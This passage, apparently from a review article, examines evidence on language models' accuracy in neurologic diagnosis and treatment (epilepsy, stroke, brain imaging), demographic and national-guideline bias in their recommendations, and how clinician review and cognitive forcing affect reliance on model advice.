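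Models did better when there were few possible answers. They extracted facts such as drug names from clinical text with F1 scores of about 0.9, but classified open-ended cases correctly only 42–54% of the time. This makes it risky to compare accuracy across conditions. In a stroke study, the question of whether to remove a clot has two possible answers, while a general neurology study may allow any diagnosis. The stroke score will probably be higher even if the model is equally good at both subjects.

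### Epilepsy

In a 2025 study of 37 cases summarised in the review, GPT-4 recognised everyone who had epilepsy (sensitivity 100%) but also diagnosed it in nearly three-quarters of the people who did not (specificity 26.7%). With 37 cases, that specificity must mean GPT-4 correctly ruled out epilepsy in either 4 of 15 people without it or 8 of 30, so the true specificity could plausibly be between about 10% and 50%.

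The positive predictive value again depends on how common the condition is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 people in each of two hypothetical clinics. One sees anyone who has blacked out, and 20% of its patients have epilepsy. The other sees people after a suspected seizure, and 60% of its patients have epilepsy.

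| | 20% have epilepsy | 60% have epilepsy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 586 | 293 |
| Correctly cleared | 214 | 107 |
| Missed | 0 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 67% |

A flag adds little in either clinic, raising the chance of epilepsy from 20% to 25% in the first and from 60% to 67% in the second. An all-clear would be much more useful if the sensitivity were 100%, but the study is too small to rule out missed cases.

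*Can ChatGPT 4.0 Diagnose Epilepsy?* (Brigo, Broggi and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on the emergency department records of 597 people in northern Italy who had come in with a first seizure or a first recurrence. ChatGPT recognised only 17.6% of the 216 who had epilepsy and correctly ruled it out in 81.4% of the rest. It was wrong about 249 patients, 33 more than if it had answered "not epilepsy" every time.

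Everyone in this study had already had a seizure, which made it harder to tell who had epilepsy. A single unprovoked seizure counts as epilepsy if the chance of another within ten years is at least 60%, but a seizure brought on by alcohol withdrawal or very low sodium does not. ChatGPT correctly classified 69 of 80 patients whose seizures had a metabolic cause, but made more errors in people who had had a stroke. Brigo and colleagues suspect that it did not account for the time between the brain injury and the seizure, which helps to distinguish a temporary reaction from epilepsy.

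Averaging the 100% and 17.6% sensitivities would not give a typical figure, because the two studies differed in their patients, records and exact question. But together they show that a clinic cannot assume a model will err on the side of caution.

Accuracy also varies across parts of the diagnosis. According to *Large Language Models in Epilepsy Care*, a review published as a conference abstract, ChatGPT was 90% accurate at identifying epilepsy syndromes and structural causes but 12.5% accurate on seizures of unknown onset.

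Functional seizures look like epileptic seizures but do not come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Ford, Pevy and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, asked GPT-4 to distinguish the two using 41 patients' own accounts. Wunsch and Hier report that GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 57%, or 64% after it had seen an example of each kind. Guessing would score 50%, and three neurologists averaged 71%. On the 18 accounts that all three neurologists classified correctly, GPT-4 reached 81%. The accounts that GPT-4 got wrong were thus often hard for neurologists too, and some may have lacked information that a video of an attack or an EEG might have supplied.

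### Choosing a stroke treatment

In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the records of 100 consecutive patients at an Israeli hospital, all with a confirmed stroke from a blocked artery. GPT-4 rated each treatment from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged five runs and counted a score above 4 as a recommendation. A stroke specialist who did not know the outcomes judged the same records.

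GPT-4 recommended the clot-dissolving drug t-PA in 11 cases where the specialist did not. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe this as 11 of 105 cases, but the cohort had 100 patients. The specialist advised t-PA for 41 of them, so GPT-4 over-recommended it for about 19% of the other 59. It also failed to recommend t-PA for six of the 41. Its advice was better on thrombectomy, in which doctors pull the clot out through a catheter. It recommended the procedure for all 42 patients who had received it.

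The 11 cases may not all be mistakes. The specialist and the treating doctors chose exactly the same treatment for only 61 of the 100 patients. GPT-4 and the specialist disagreed about whether to treat at all in 20 cases. After reading GPT-4's reasons, the specialist preferred its answer in three of these and found it acceptable in two more. However, the cohort included no patients with strokes caused by bleeding, whom t-PA would harm most.

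Models do not always tend to over-treat. In another study in the review, GPT-3 wrongly selected 2 of 50 patients for thrombectomy but missed 10 of the 50 who were suitable.

Accuracy on one stroke task also does little to predict accuracy on another. In the Israeli cohort, 13 patients died within 90 days, and GPT-4 had ranked 10 of them among the 25 patients at highest risk. But in a separate group of 230 patients, GPT-4's predictions of stroke severity after a week barely correlated with the actual severity (0.054, where 1 would be perfect). Adding a conventional statistical model raised the correlation to 0.513.

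### Locating the source of a problem

Before epilepsy surgery, doctors try to find where the seizures start. One clue is what happens during a seizure, such as a rising feeling in the stomach or a sudden loss of speech. In *Clinical Value of ChatGPT for Epilepsy Presurgical Decision-Making*, Luo, Jiao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of seizures from 852 published cases and 184 cases at a hospital in Taiwan. The model could name one or more of six brain regions. The table shows how often it named the right one without any worked examples in the prompt.

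| Where the seizures started | Published cases | Taiwan hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontal lobe | 90% | 87% |
| Temporal lobe | 81% | 81% |
| Occipital lobe | 42% | 38% |
| Parietal lobe | 26% | 34% |
| Insula, folded beneath the surface | 47% | 20% |
| Cingulate, on the inner surface | 3% | 0% |

GPT-4 found 61–63% of the seizure sources in 100 of the published cases, depending on the prompt, while five epilepsy specialists found 49–51%. Its lead came from the frontal and temporal lobes, which accounted for 80% of the Taiwan cases. In the cingulate, GPT-4 found 12% of the sources, while the specialists found between none and half. Repeatedly naming the two most common regions would raise the overall score, and GPT-4 did no better than the specialists on a measure that penalised wrong regions. A high average does not help a patient whose seizures start in the cingulate, because surgery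 on the wrong region will not stop the seizures.

Luo and colleagues attribute the weak results to how rarely these regions appear in the data. Short descriptions may also have contributed. One record described a 14-year-old's symptoms only as "speech arrest and lower speech intensity". His seizures came from the insula, which GPT-4 included in its answer but four of the five specialists did not. A surgical team would also have an EEG and an MRI.

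GPT-4 had a similar weakness in stroke. In the 46-case test of locating lesions that Wunsch and Hier describe, it did worst on the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Damage there may be obvious only when someone watches the patient walk or reach for a target, so brief notes could explain some of the errors.

### Brain scans and the decisions after them

Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues tested 20 models, which did best on tumours and worst on multiple sclerosis and rarer abnormalities such as abscesses and cysts. The models also had to name the disease subtype, the type of scan and its plane from each image, and they rarely got the last two wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat did best overall.

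A tumour often appears as one large mass, which a single image can show. Multiple sclerosis tends to cause small, scattered patches, and a radiologist considers how many there are, where they lie and whether new ones have appeared since the last scan. One image cannot show all that. The ranking may therefore reflect the use of single images in the test as much as differences between the diseases.

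Even for tumours, the models were much less accurate on the subtype than on the main diagnosis, and the subtype often determines the treatment. One of the benchmark's source collections lists tuberculomas, lumps caused by tuberculosis, under "tumour", so a model could give the correct main diagnosis without showing that the patient needs antibiotics.

Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models kept giving the original diagnosis after researchers digitally erased the lesion from brain scans. All the benchmark's images come from public collections, so some may have been in the models' training data.

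Multiple sclerosis remains difficult for models to identify, even from written records. Wunsch and Hier describe a study in which GPT-4 classified 125 people from their clinical notes and laboratory results. It correctly identified all ten people with related disorders and nine of the ten healthy people, but only 70% of the 105 with multiple sclerosis.

Deciding how to treat a tumour is a separate task from recognising it. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, the model's advice on radiotherapy matched the decision of a hospital's tumour specialists in 76% of 101 prospectively collected cases. According to Gorenshtein and colleagues, the model tended to recommend radiotherapy in borderline cases where waiting might have been just as reasonable.

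One of the highest scores in the review is for Parkinson's disease. Models using transcripts of 66 speech samples were 98.4% accurate at judging whether a patient's medication was working at the time. Everyone in that study already had the diagnosis. Accuracy was 78% in another study that used speech to distinguish people with Parkinson's from people without it.

### Retrieval, agents and easier tasks

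Developers can often improve a model's results without changing the model, for example by adding retrieval or by splitting the work among several "agents", which are copies of a model with different instructions. On questions from a multiple sclerosis course, retrieval raised GPT-4o's score from 81.1% to 86.8% on multiple-choice items and from 66.7% to 76.2% on open questions. Using a team of agents raised the score of Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model, from 69.5% to 89.2% on neurology board questions.

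Gorenshtein and colleagues report an average gain of 28 percentage points from such additions, which is probably too high. Their average includes the five-case study in which GPT-4 with retrieval outscored neurologists. Nobody tested the same model without retrieval, so that difference does not measure the gain from retrieval. Their largest gain, from 22% to 90% on classifying brain tumours from pathology reports, is also doubtful, because the review elsewhere gives the starting figure as 0%.

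The largest test of agents in neurology concerns stroke. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent summarises the case, a second works through four steps based on guidelines, and a third chooses between a clot-dissolving drug, thrombectomy, standard medical treatment and "not an ischaemic stroke". The system raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 68.5% to 83.0%. About half the patients had received standard medical treatment, so recommending it for everyone would have been about 50% accurate.

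The gains held beyond the first hospital. The best result was 85.1% at the first hospital, 81.3% at a second and 75.0% on published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients. But Yan and colleagues excluded cases with incomplete information, which emergency doctors cannot do. Across six models, about a fifth of the system's answers still contained invented information and a quarter omitted something important. An automated grader also interpreted the free-text answers of the models working alone, and its errors could have affected the comparison.

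A model can also be useful despite many false alarms if the task tolerates them. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, on 503 messages from patients to an epilepsy clinic. Five epilepsy specialists judged whether each message was urgent, and all five agreed on 384. Five of the six models flagged every message that all the specialists considered urgent, but only 19–53% of the flags were right, depending on the model.

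The published rates imply that GPT-5 flagged about 60 of the 384 messages to find 13 urgent ones. The 37-case epilepsy study showed the same pattern of perfect sensitivity and many false positives, but here a false positive means only that someone reads a message sooner than necessary. On the full set, which included messages the specialists disagreed about, GPT-5 caught 98% of the messages that most specialists considered urgent. With just 13 clear emergencies in the test, though, a model that misses one in ten could easily have caught them all.

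### What newer models have fixed

Most of these figures come from GPT-4 or other models that developers have since replaced. Current models are better at answering neurology questions. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of a large set of US board-style questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 82%. *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance* (Cho and Sekaran, 2026) tested three newer models in April 2026 on 83 sample questions from the UK specialist examination in neurology. ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini each scored 94.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.5%. The pass mark for the full 2025 examination was 55.5%. The sample questions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

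Exam questions also supply the findings. One question described a woman who became dizzy after a car crash, mostly when she first sat up in the morning. The official answer was a harmless inner ear disorder, but Gemini chose a torn artery in the neck. In a clinic, a doctor could move her head into certain positions to see whether this triggered the dizziness.

False alarms on brain scans seem to have fallen as well. In *Evaluation of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Algorithms’ Diagnostic Efficacy in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, ChatGPT-4o reported the location of a stroke in 53 of 55 healthy people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 14. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*, GPT-5 gave false positives for 16.4% of 110 people without a stroke and missed none of 110 strokes. The studies used different patients, which may explain some of the improvement.

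Half the scans in the GPT-5 study showed a stroke, and 86% of GPT-5's positive answers were right at that prevalence. The researchers drew the comparison group from 880 scans without a stroke. If GPT-5 had read all 880 at the same error rate, it would have raised about 144 false alarms alongside the 110 real strokes, and only 43% of its positive answers would have been right.

Advice on real patients has been less impressive. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Stroke Management*, Suvarna, Makhoul and colleagues tested the versions of ChatGPT, DoximityGPT and OpenEvidence available in autumn 2025 on 25 real stroke cases. The products' advice on immediate treatment matched the decisions of two neurologists in 44–68% of cases, with OpenEvidence scoring highest. The researchers chose five cases for each of five causes of stroke, so uncommon causes made up a larger share of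 the test cases than of a hospital's stroke patients.

Few studies have tested old and new models on the same neurologic cases. *Symptom-Only Localization of Brainstem Ischemia Using Large Language Models Versus Neurologists* did so with 109 patients who had a stroke in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. The task was to identify which of the brainstem's three parts was damaged, using only the symptoms. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right in 56.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 48.6%.

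GPT-5 was less accurate than GPT-4 overall but did a little better on the rarer sites. In 77 of the patients the damage was in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, so answering "pons" every time would have scored 71%, more than any of these models. GPT-4 found 74% of the strokes in the pons but only one of 16 in the medulla, the lowest part. GPT-5 found 55% and five of 16. If each part counts equally, GPT-5 averages 41% and GPT-4 33%. Neither could locate these strokes reliably, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o did significantly better than several of the neurologists, which suggests that the symptoms alone often do not identify the site.

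### What a stronger model cannot fix

A stronger model would probably correct errors of knowledge and logic when the record contains everything needed. In one case in the Israeli stroke study, GPT-4 linked a narrowed artery on the right side of the brain to weakness on the right side of the body, although each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite side. Ignoring the gap between a brain injury and a seizure is a similar mistake. The examination scores suggest that knowledge of rare diseases should also improve.

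GPT-4 may have over-recommended t-PA partly because of where the researchers set the threshold. If they had required a score of 5 instead of 4, GPT-4 would have recommended the drug to fewer patients, but it might also have missed more who needed it. Hospitals would have to choose that balance for any model. Borderline radiotherapy decisions pose a different problem, because even a better model cannot match the experts more closely than they match each other.

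A model cannot use a finding that nobody recorded. When Shmilovitch and colleagues removed the description of the patient's symptoms and examination from the records, GPT-4's agreement with the specialist on whether to treat fell from 0.85 to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scans matter too. In a study of stroke screening before patients reached hospital, GPT-4 missed many brain bleeds. Wunsch and Hier describe a smaller model with access to CT scans that distinguished bleeds from blocked arteries every time. That model had also been specially trained, so the scans may not explain the whole difference.

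Doctors sometimes have to decide before the information they need exists. *Large Language Models in Neurological Practice* compared diagnoses at admission with those at discharge for 28 patients. Neurologists were right in 75% of cases, ChatGPT-3.5 in 54% and Gemini in 46%. The neurologist and both models thought one patient in their sixties had had a stroke, but the final diagnosis was damage to the radial nerve, which runs down the arm and controls the muscles that lift the wrist. A current model might have raised that possibility from the same notes, but someone would still have had to test the nerve.

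## Whether recommendations hold across patient groups, languages and countries

A model may diagnose migraine well on average and still give different advice to two people with the same headache because one is Black or homeless. Researchers test for this by writing one case, changing a single detail such as age, sex, race, income, language or country, and comparing the recommendations.

Some differences in recommendations between patient groups are medically justified. Carbamazepine, an anti-seizure drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant that is far more common in parts of Asia. A model that advises a genetic test first for a patient of Han Chinese ancestry, but not for one of Norwegian ancestry, is following good practice. It would be biased if it advised an MRI for a well-off patient with dizziness but not for a poor patient with the same symptoms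 and signs.

Models also change their answers at random, so a fair test first runs the identical prompt several times. If the recommendation changes in 8% of those reruns and in 8% of comparisons between a Black and a White patient, race probably made no difference. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate for identical prompts the noise floor.

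Adding a detail to a case can also make it contradictory. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions. Six models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. But if a question did not open with the patient's age, the program inserted "45-year-old", even before a case about a newborn. Some answers may therefore have changed because the added text made the question confusing.

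### Whose guidelines a model follows

The right scan for a patient can depend on the country. In suspected stroke, US hospitals usually start with CT, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French hospitals favour early MRI. A model should therefore give doctors in Boston and Lille different advice about the same patient.

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, all now old, on 30 cases invented for the study. In each case, a US guideline conflicted with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European society about whether to scan, which scan to use, when to do it or how.

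When the prompt contained only the case, each model followed the US guideline in 27 of 30 cases. When the researchers translated the cases into French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26. The researchers then named the guideline they wanted the model to use, and the table shows how many of 30 answers followed the named guideline.

| | DeepSeek R1 | o3 | Mistral Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
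| US guideline named | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Non-US guideline named | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Non-US guideline named, with web search | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Non-US guideline named, full text attached | 26 | 27 | 24 |

The first result shows only what the models do by default, because the prompts did not give the patient's country. The failures with a named guideline are harder to excuse, because the user had specified which one to follow. Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training text dominated by English and American sources, which would explain why the French and Chinese models showed it too.

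Attaching the guideline helped most, though less than the article's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, every model scored above 90%, but in the results Mistral scored 86.7% across US and non-US guidelines combined. The researchers ran the earlier tests through a programming interface and the web-search and attachment tests on the companies' public websites, so other differences between the interface and the websites may explain part of the gain.

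The researchers later tested MedGemma 1.5, a much smaller model that Google trained for medicine. When they didn't name a guideline, the model followed the US guideline in 19 of 30 cases and neither guideline in the other 11. When they named a non-US guideline, the model followed it in one of 30 cases.

Because the researchers chose cases where guidelines conflict, the 90% doesn't measure how often a French doctor would get American advice on everyday questions. Newer models may also get more local rules right. GPT-6 Astra did well on Epstein's questions about Australian practice, though those covered different subjects. The study tested only English and French, so it is weak evidence of how a model would answer in Bengali or Swahili.

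### A thousand emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known test of whether patients' identities change models' recommendations in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. TechTarget reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and each appeared with 31 identities and once with none.

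The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the patient was Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. These differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 500 synthetic cases, found that GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for one with no stated identity. But across all nine models, describing a patient as Black, unhoused or transgender raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. With hundreds of thousands of answers, even a difference that small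 can be statistically significant.

UCSF reported that instructions in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases. They found that the bias remained, with no improvement over GPT-4o and apparently worse results on several measures.

### Dizziness, pain and scans

The closest neurologic equivalent is a study of dizziness, which can come from the inner ear or a stroke. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 synthetic emergency cases, each with 33 patient descriptions and a neutral version. The models recommended brain imaging 4 percentage points more often for low-income patients. They recommended mental health referral 7.7 points less often for homeless patients and 12.2 points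 less often for Black transgender women.

Some of these effects are the opposite of those in the Nature Medicine study, where high-income patients got more scans and unhoused patients got more mental health assessments. The two studies used different models and questions, so a hospital has no single direction of bias to correct for. Tessler and colleagues also found that the differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information.

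The strongest null result concerns pain. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, on 56 cases that included migraine and low back pain. They described the patient as a man or woman of one of four races, or gave only a name that suggested sex and race. None of the 1,386 differences from a White man remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the 50 cases that a clinician wrote for an earlier study, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

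The results for opioids were less precise, and some models' answers could still differ by 10 percentage points or more between patient groups. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's group. For the same White man, 6% to 93% of answers recommended the higher opioid dose, depending on the model and its settings.

AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, describes a study of ten models and 1,000 acute pain cases that did find differences. The models recommended more or stronger opioids for unhoused, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients, but also rated these groups as more likely to become addicted. Young and Matthews did not test homelessness or sexual orientation, which may explain part of the disagreement. In their study, the few significant differences within a single model also favoured Black patients. Neither study found the undertreatment of Black patients' pain that is well documented among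 clinicians.

Other null results also need careful interpretation. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, the model diagnosed all 45 cases correctly regardless of which of four races the researchers added. The cases were too easy to reveal a difference.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 286 harder cases from the journal *Radiology* and concluded that the models were biased (*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*). But only 10 of their 216 comparisons between races were significant, and chance would produce about 11 at their threshold. Given written findings, GPT-5 answered correctly 80.5–82.3% of the time for every combination of race and sex, with no significant difference between races.

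Searches found no similar tests of stroke treatment, dementia or epilepsy. For those conditions, a hospital would have to rely on studies of other patients or do its own.

### When the findings leave room for doubt

Research on eating disorders illustrates how much a patient's identity can matter when a diagnosis is uncertain. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 cases and gave them to ten older models. Half clearly described anorexia nervosa, and the models diagnosed it almost every time. The other half were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the patient ate little and had lost weight but denied being preoccupied with food.

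Given the same symptoms in the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino and Latina patients. All ten models diagnosed it more often in Black patients than in White patients. Depression was a reasonable answer in many of these cases, but the diagnosis should not have depended on the patient's race.

The models had to name one diagnosis, which probably enlarged the gap. A model that finds anorexia slightly more likely than depression will name only anorexia, and a small shift in those probabilities can reverse the answer. A list of possible diagnoses with probabilities might have changed much less. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with epileptic and functional seizures, because neurologists face similar uncertainty when they try to tell them apart from a patient's description.

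Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. The models chose the low-income child over the high-income child in 40 of 42 decisions, and most models chose Black and Hispanic children over White children for most kinds of risk. Western models tended to choose the rural child over the city child, while Chinese models tended to choose the city child.

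Childhood obesity is more common in some of these groups, so the answers may partly reflect real statistics. The study also asked about risk, not treatment. A doctor who already knows a child's diet, sleep and weight has less reason to rely on the average for the child's group, and the study doesn't show whether the models would still rely on it if they had the same details.

### What a fixed case leaves out

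Fixed-case tests use the same well-written record for every patient, but real records differ in quality before a model sees them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of AI in dementia, cites a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems that made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers. If such a system writes the notes in a memory clinic, the model may receive a worse account of a Black patient's symptoms and treat it the same way as any other patient's.

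People also have unequal access to tests, so some records contain no MRI or specialist examination. If the dizziness results hold more widely, bias would be worst for patients whose records contain the least information.

Patients who write to a model themselves may reveal their ethnicity, sex or age without stating it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that markers of these traits in a person's writing changed the medical advice models gave. A test that only replaces "White" with "Black" would miss this effect.

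A model can even pass a fixed-case test because of an error. Scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment vary with education and language as well as with disease. Suppose two people score 22 out of 30, and one of them left school at 12 and took the test in a second language. A model that rates dementia as equally likely in both would pass, but it will wrongly flag dementia more often in people with little schooling. Finding that error requires comparing the model's output with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

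### Clinicians have biases too

Young and Matthews review evidence on how clinicians assess and treat pain. In one emergency department study, women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of women received an opioid compared with 56% of men. In another study, half of the White medical students and residents believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. A model that treats these patients equally would be an improvement, even if it is imperfect in other ways.

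Few studies give clinicians and models the same cases. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* did so in 2023 with two early chatbots and 19 cases, none neurologic. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for White women but not for Black women. The researchers kept only the first answer to each version of a case, so some of the differences they found could be random.

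A clinician who reviews a model's recommendations can narrow or widen the gap in error rates between patient groups. Suppose a model fails to advise a necessary MRI for 10% of patients in one group and 20% in another. If clinicians catch half of these omissions in both groups, the rates fall to 5% and 10%, and the gap halves. If they catch 60% in the first group and 20% in the second, the rates fall to 4% and 16%. Both groups then have fewer omissions than with the model alone, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 12.

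Clinicians may also accept biased advice, as Jabbour and colleagues showed in an experiment with a deliberately biased image model. To find out how clinicians handle a language model's recommendations, a hospital could plant the same omission in matched cases that differ only in the patient's identity, then compare how often clinicians catch it.

### What a local check needs

A hospital can run a fixed-case test on its own notes without knowing the right diagnoses. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services, so cost is rarely an obstacle. They recommend using several names for each group, measuring the noise floor and testing the set-up that clinicians will use. A hospital outside the US should include some cases where local and American guidelines conflict.

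Measuring accuracy in each group takes far more work, because it requires patients with confirmed diagnoses. For a 95% confidence interval, the number needed is roughly:

Confirmed cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

If a hospital expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139 confirmed cases, for each condition in each patient group. Eight conditions in four groups make 32 combinations, which require about 4,450 cases in total.

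If one patient in 20 has the condition, the hospital needs to follow about 2,780 patients in that group to find 139 cases. It also needs people without the condition to measure specificity. With 139 cases in each of two groups, it can estimate the difference between their sensitivities only to within about 7 percentage points.

Few hospitals could do all this alone, but several that use the same model and set-up could pool their cases. Pooling results across patient groups is riskier because it can hide poor performance in a small group. If a model's sensitivity is 60% for the tenth of patients who need an interpreter and 90% for the rest, the pooled figure is 87%.

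Statisticians can instead estimate all the groups together, so that a result based on few cases moves part of the way towards the overall average. If a model caught 15 of 20 cases in a small group and 90% overall, the estimate for the small group would fall between 75% and 90%. This stops a few unlucky cases from causing alarm, but it can also make the model's performance look better than it is in a group where it does badly.

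A hospital with limited resources should start with conditions where a missed diagnosis does the most harm. It might choose bleeding around the brain and pressure on the spinal cord, and compare patients who need an interpreter with those who do not. Testing both conditions in both groups would take about 556 cases. A missed migraine seldom leaves someone paralysed, although migraine is much more common and would be quicker to study.

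Sensitivity measured only on confirmed cases can be misleading. If doctors order fewer scans for one group, some of its strokes go undiagnosed and don't count as misses, so the model's sensitivity in that group looks too high. To correct for this, the hospital can follow up a random sample from every group, including people whom neither the model nor the doctor suspected of having a stroke.

The check needs repeating after each update or change of settings. When Young and Matthews switched on step-by-step reasoning in one DeepSeek model, it recommended opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often for the same cases.

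After an update, the hospital can run the new version on the same 139 patients. If it misses 12 patients whom the old version caught and catches two whom the old version missed, sensitivity has fallen by about 7 points. A gap that size between two separate sets of 139 patients could easily be due to chance, but on the same patients, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The hospital should also add recent cases to the set, because its patients and guidelines will change too.

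## Ways of arranging clinician review and keeping clinicians' skills

A good review arrangement would help clinicians keep their correct answers when the model is wrong (raising the retention rate) without leading them to reject its good advice (lowering the adoption rate). Most remedies researchers have tested aim to improve retention. They also require clinicians who can do the task without help, and years of working with a model may weaken that ability.

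### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing requires clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's. A doctor who has already written "myasthenia gravis" and listed the drooping eyelids and the antibodies can weigh that evidence against a confident suggestion of ALS. AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* quotes Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatry professor, as saying, "Do the work first, consult AI second." According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode gives similar advice in a 2026 review for JAMA Internal Medicine and wants developers to design software that lets doctors reach their own view of the case first.

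The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which participants became less accurate as the AI did, tested this advice. Half of the 48 participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

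The researchers had predicted the opposite. But with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block could be chance. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Judging first also did not help people notice that the AI had become less reliable. Three participants in each group mentioned this without prompting, and when asked directly, eight of those who had judged first said they had noticed, compared with ten of the others.

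The participants who judged first gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's, although they had not become worse at listening. Their confidence in their unaided judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that participants who kept disagreeing with it doubted themselves rather than the AI.

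This is one experiment with an extreme failure and a yes-or-no task. A heart sound gives a clinician little evidence for disputing a recommendation, whereas a neurologic case contains findings the clinician can point to, so writing them down first might help more in neurology. Schlicker and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing did reduce over-reliance. Brode's advice is reasonable, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes clinicians' final answers more accurate.

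A clinic also needs clinicians' recorded first opinions to calculate adoption and retention rates, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the habit of recording them may preserve diagnostic skill. Writing them would take 21 minutes a day for a neurologist who sees 14 patients and spends 90 seconds on each opinion.

The clinician's opinion should also stay out of the prompt, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues GPT-4 tended to repeat clinicians' diagnoses when the prompt included them. Bihorac suggests that before buying a system, hospitals ask the vendor for a demonstration in which a physician and the AI get the same case, each records an impression before seeing the other's, and the hospital watches what happens when they disagree.

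### Warning clinicians about doubtful answers

A clinician who can't check every answer carefully could concentrate on those most likely to be wrong. The team behind the Lahore trial tested a system for flagging such answers in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained a serious planted error. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged those of three language models from different families.

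Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may recover about half of that loss. The confidence interval ranges from a tenth of that loss to nearly all of it, and the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The physicians got both parts of the warning together, so the result doesn't show which part helped. The benchmark figure is the more doubtful part because it describes average performance on other cases, and a similar figure in the heart-sound experiment may have led people to trust an AI that was no longer reliable.

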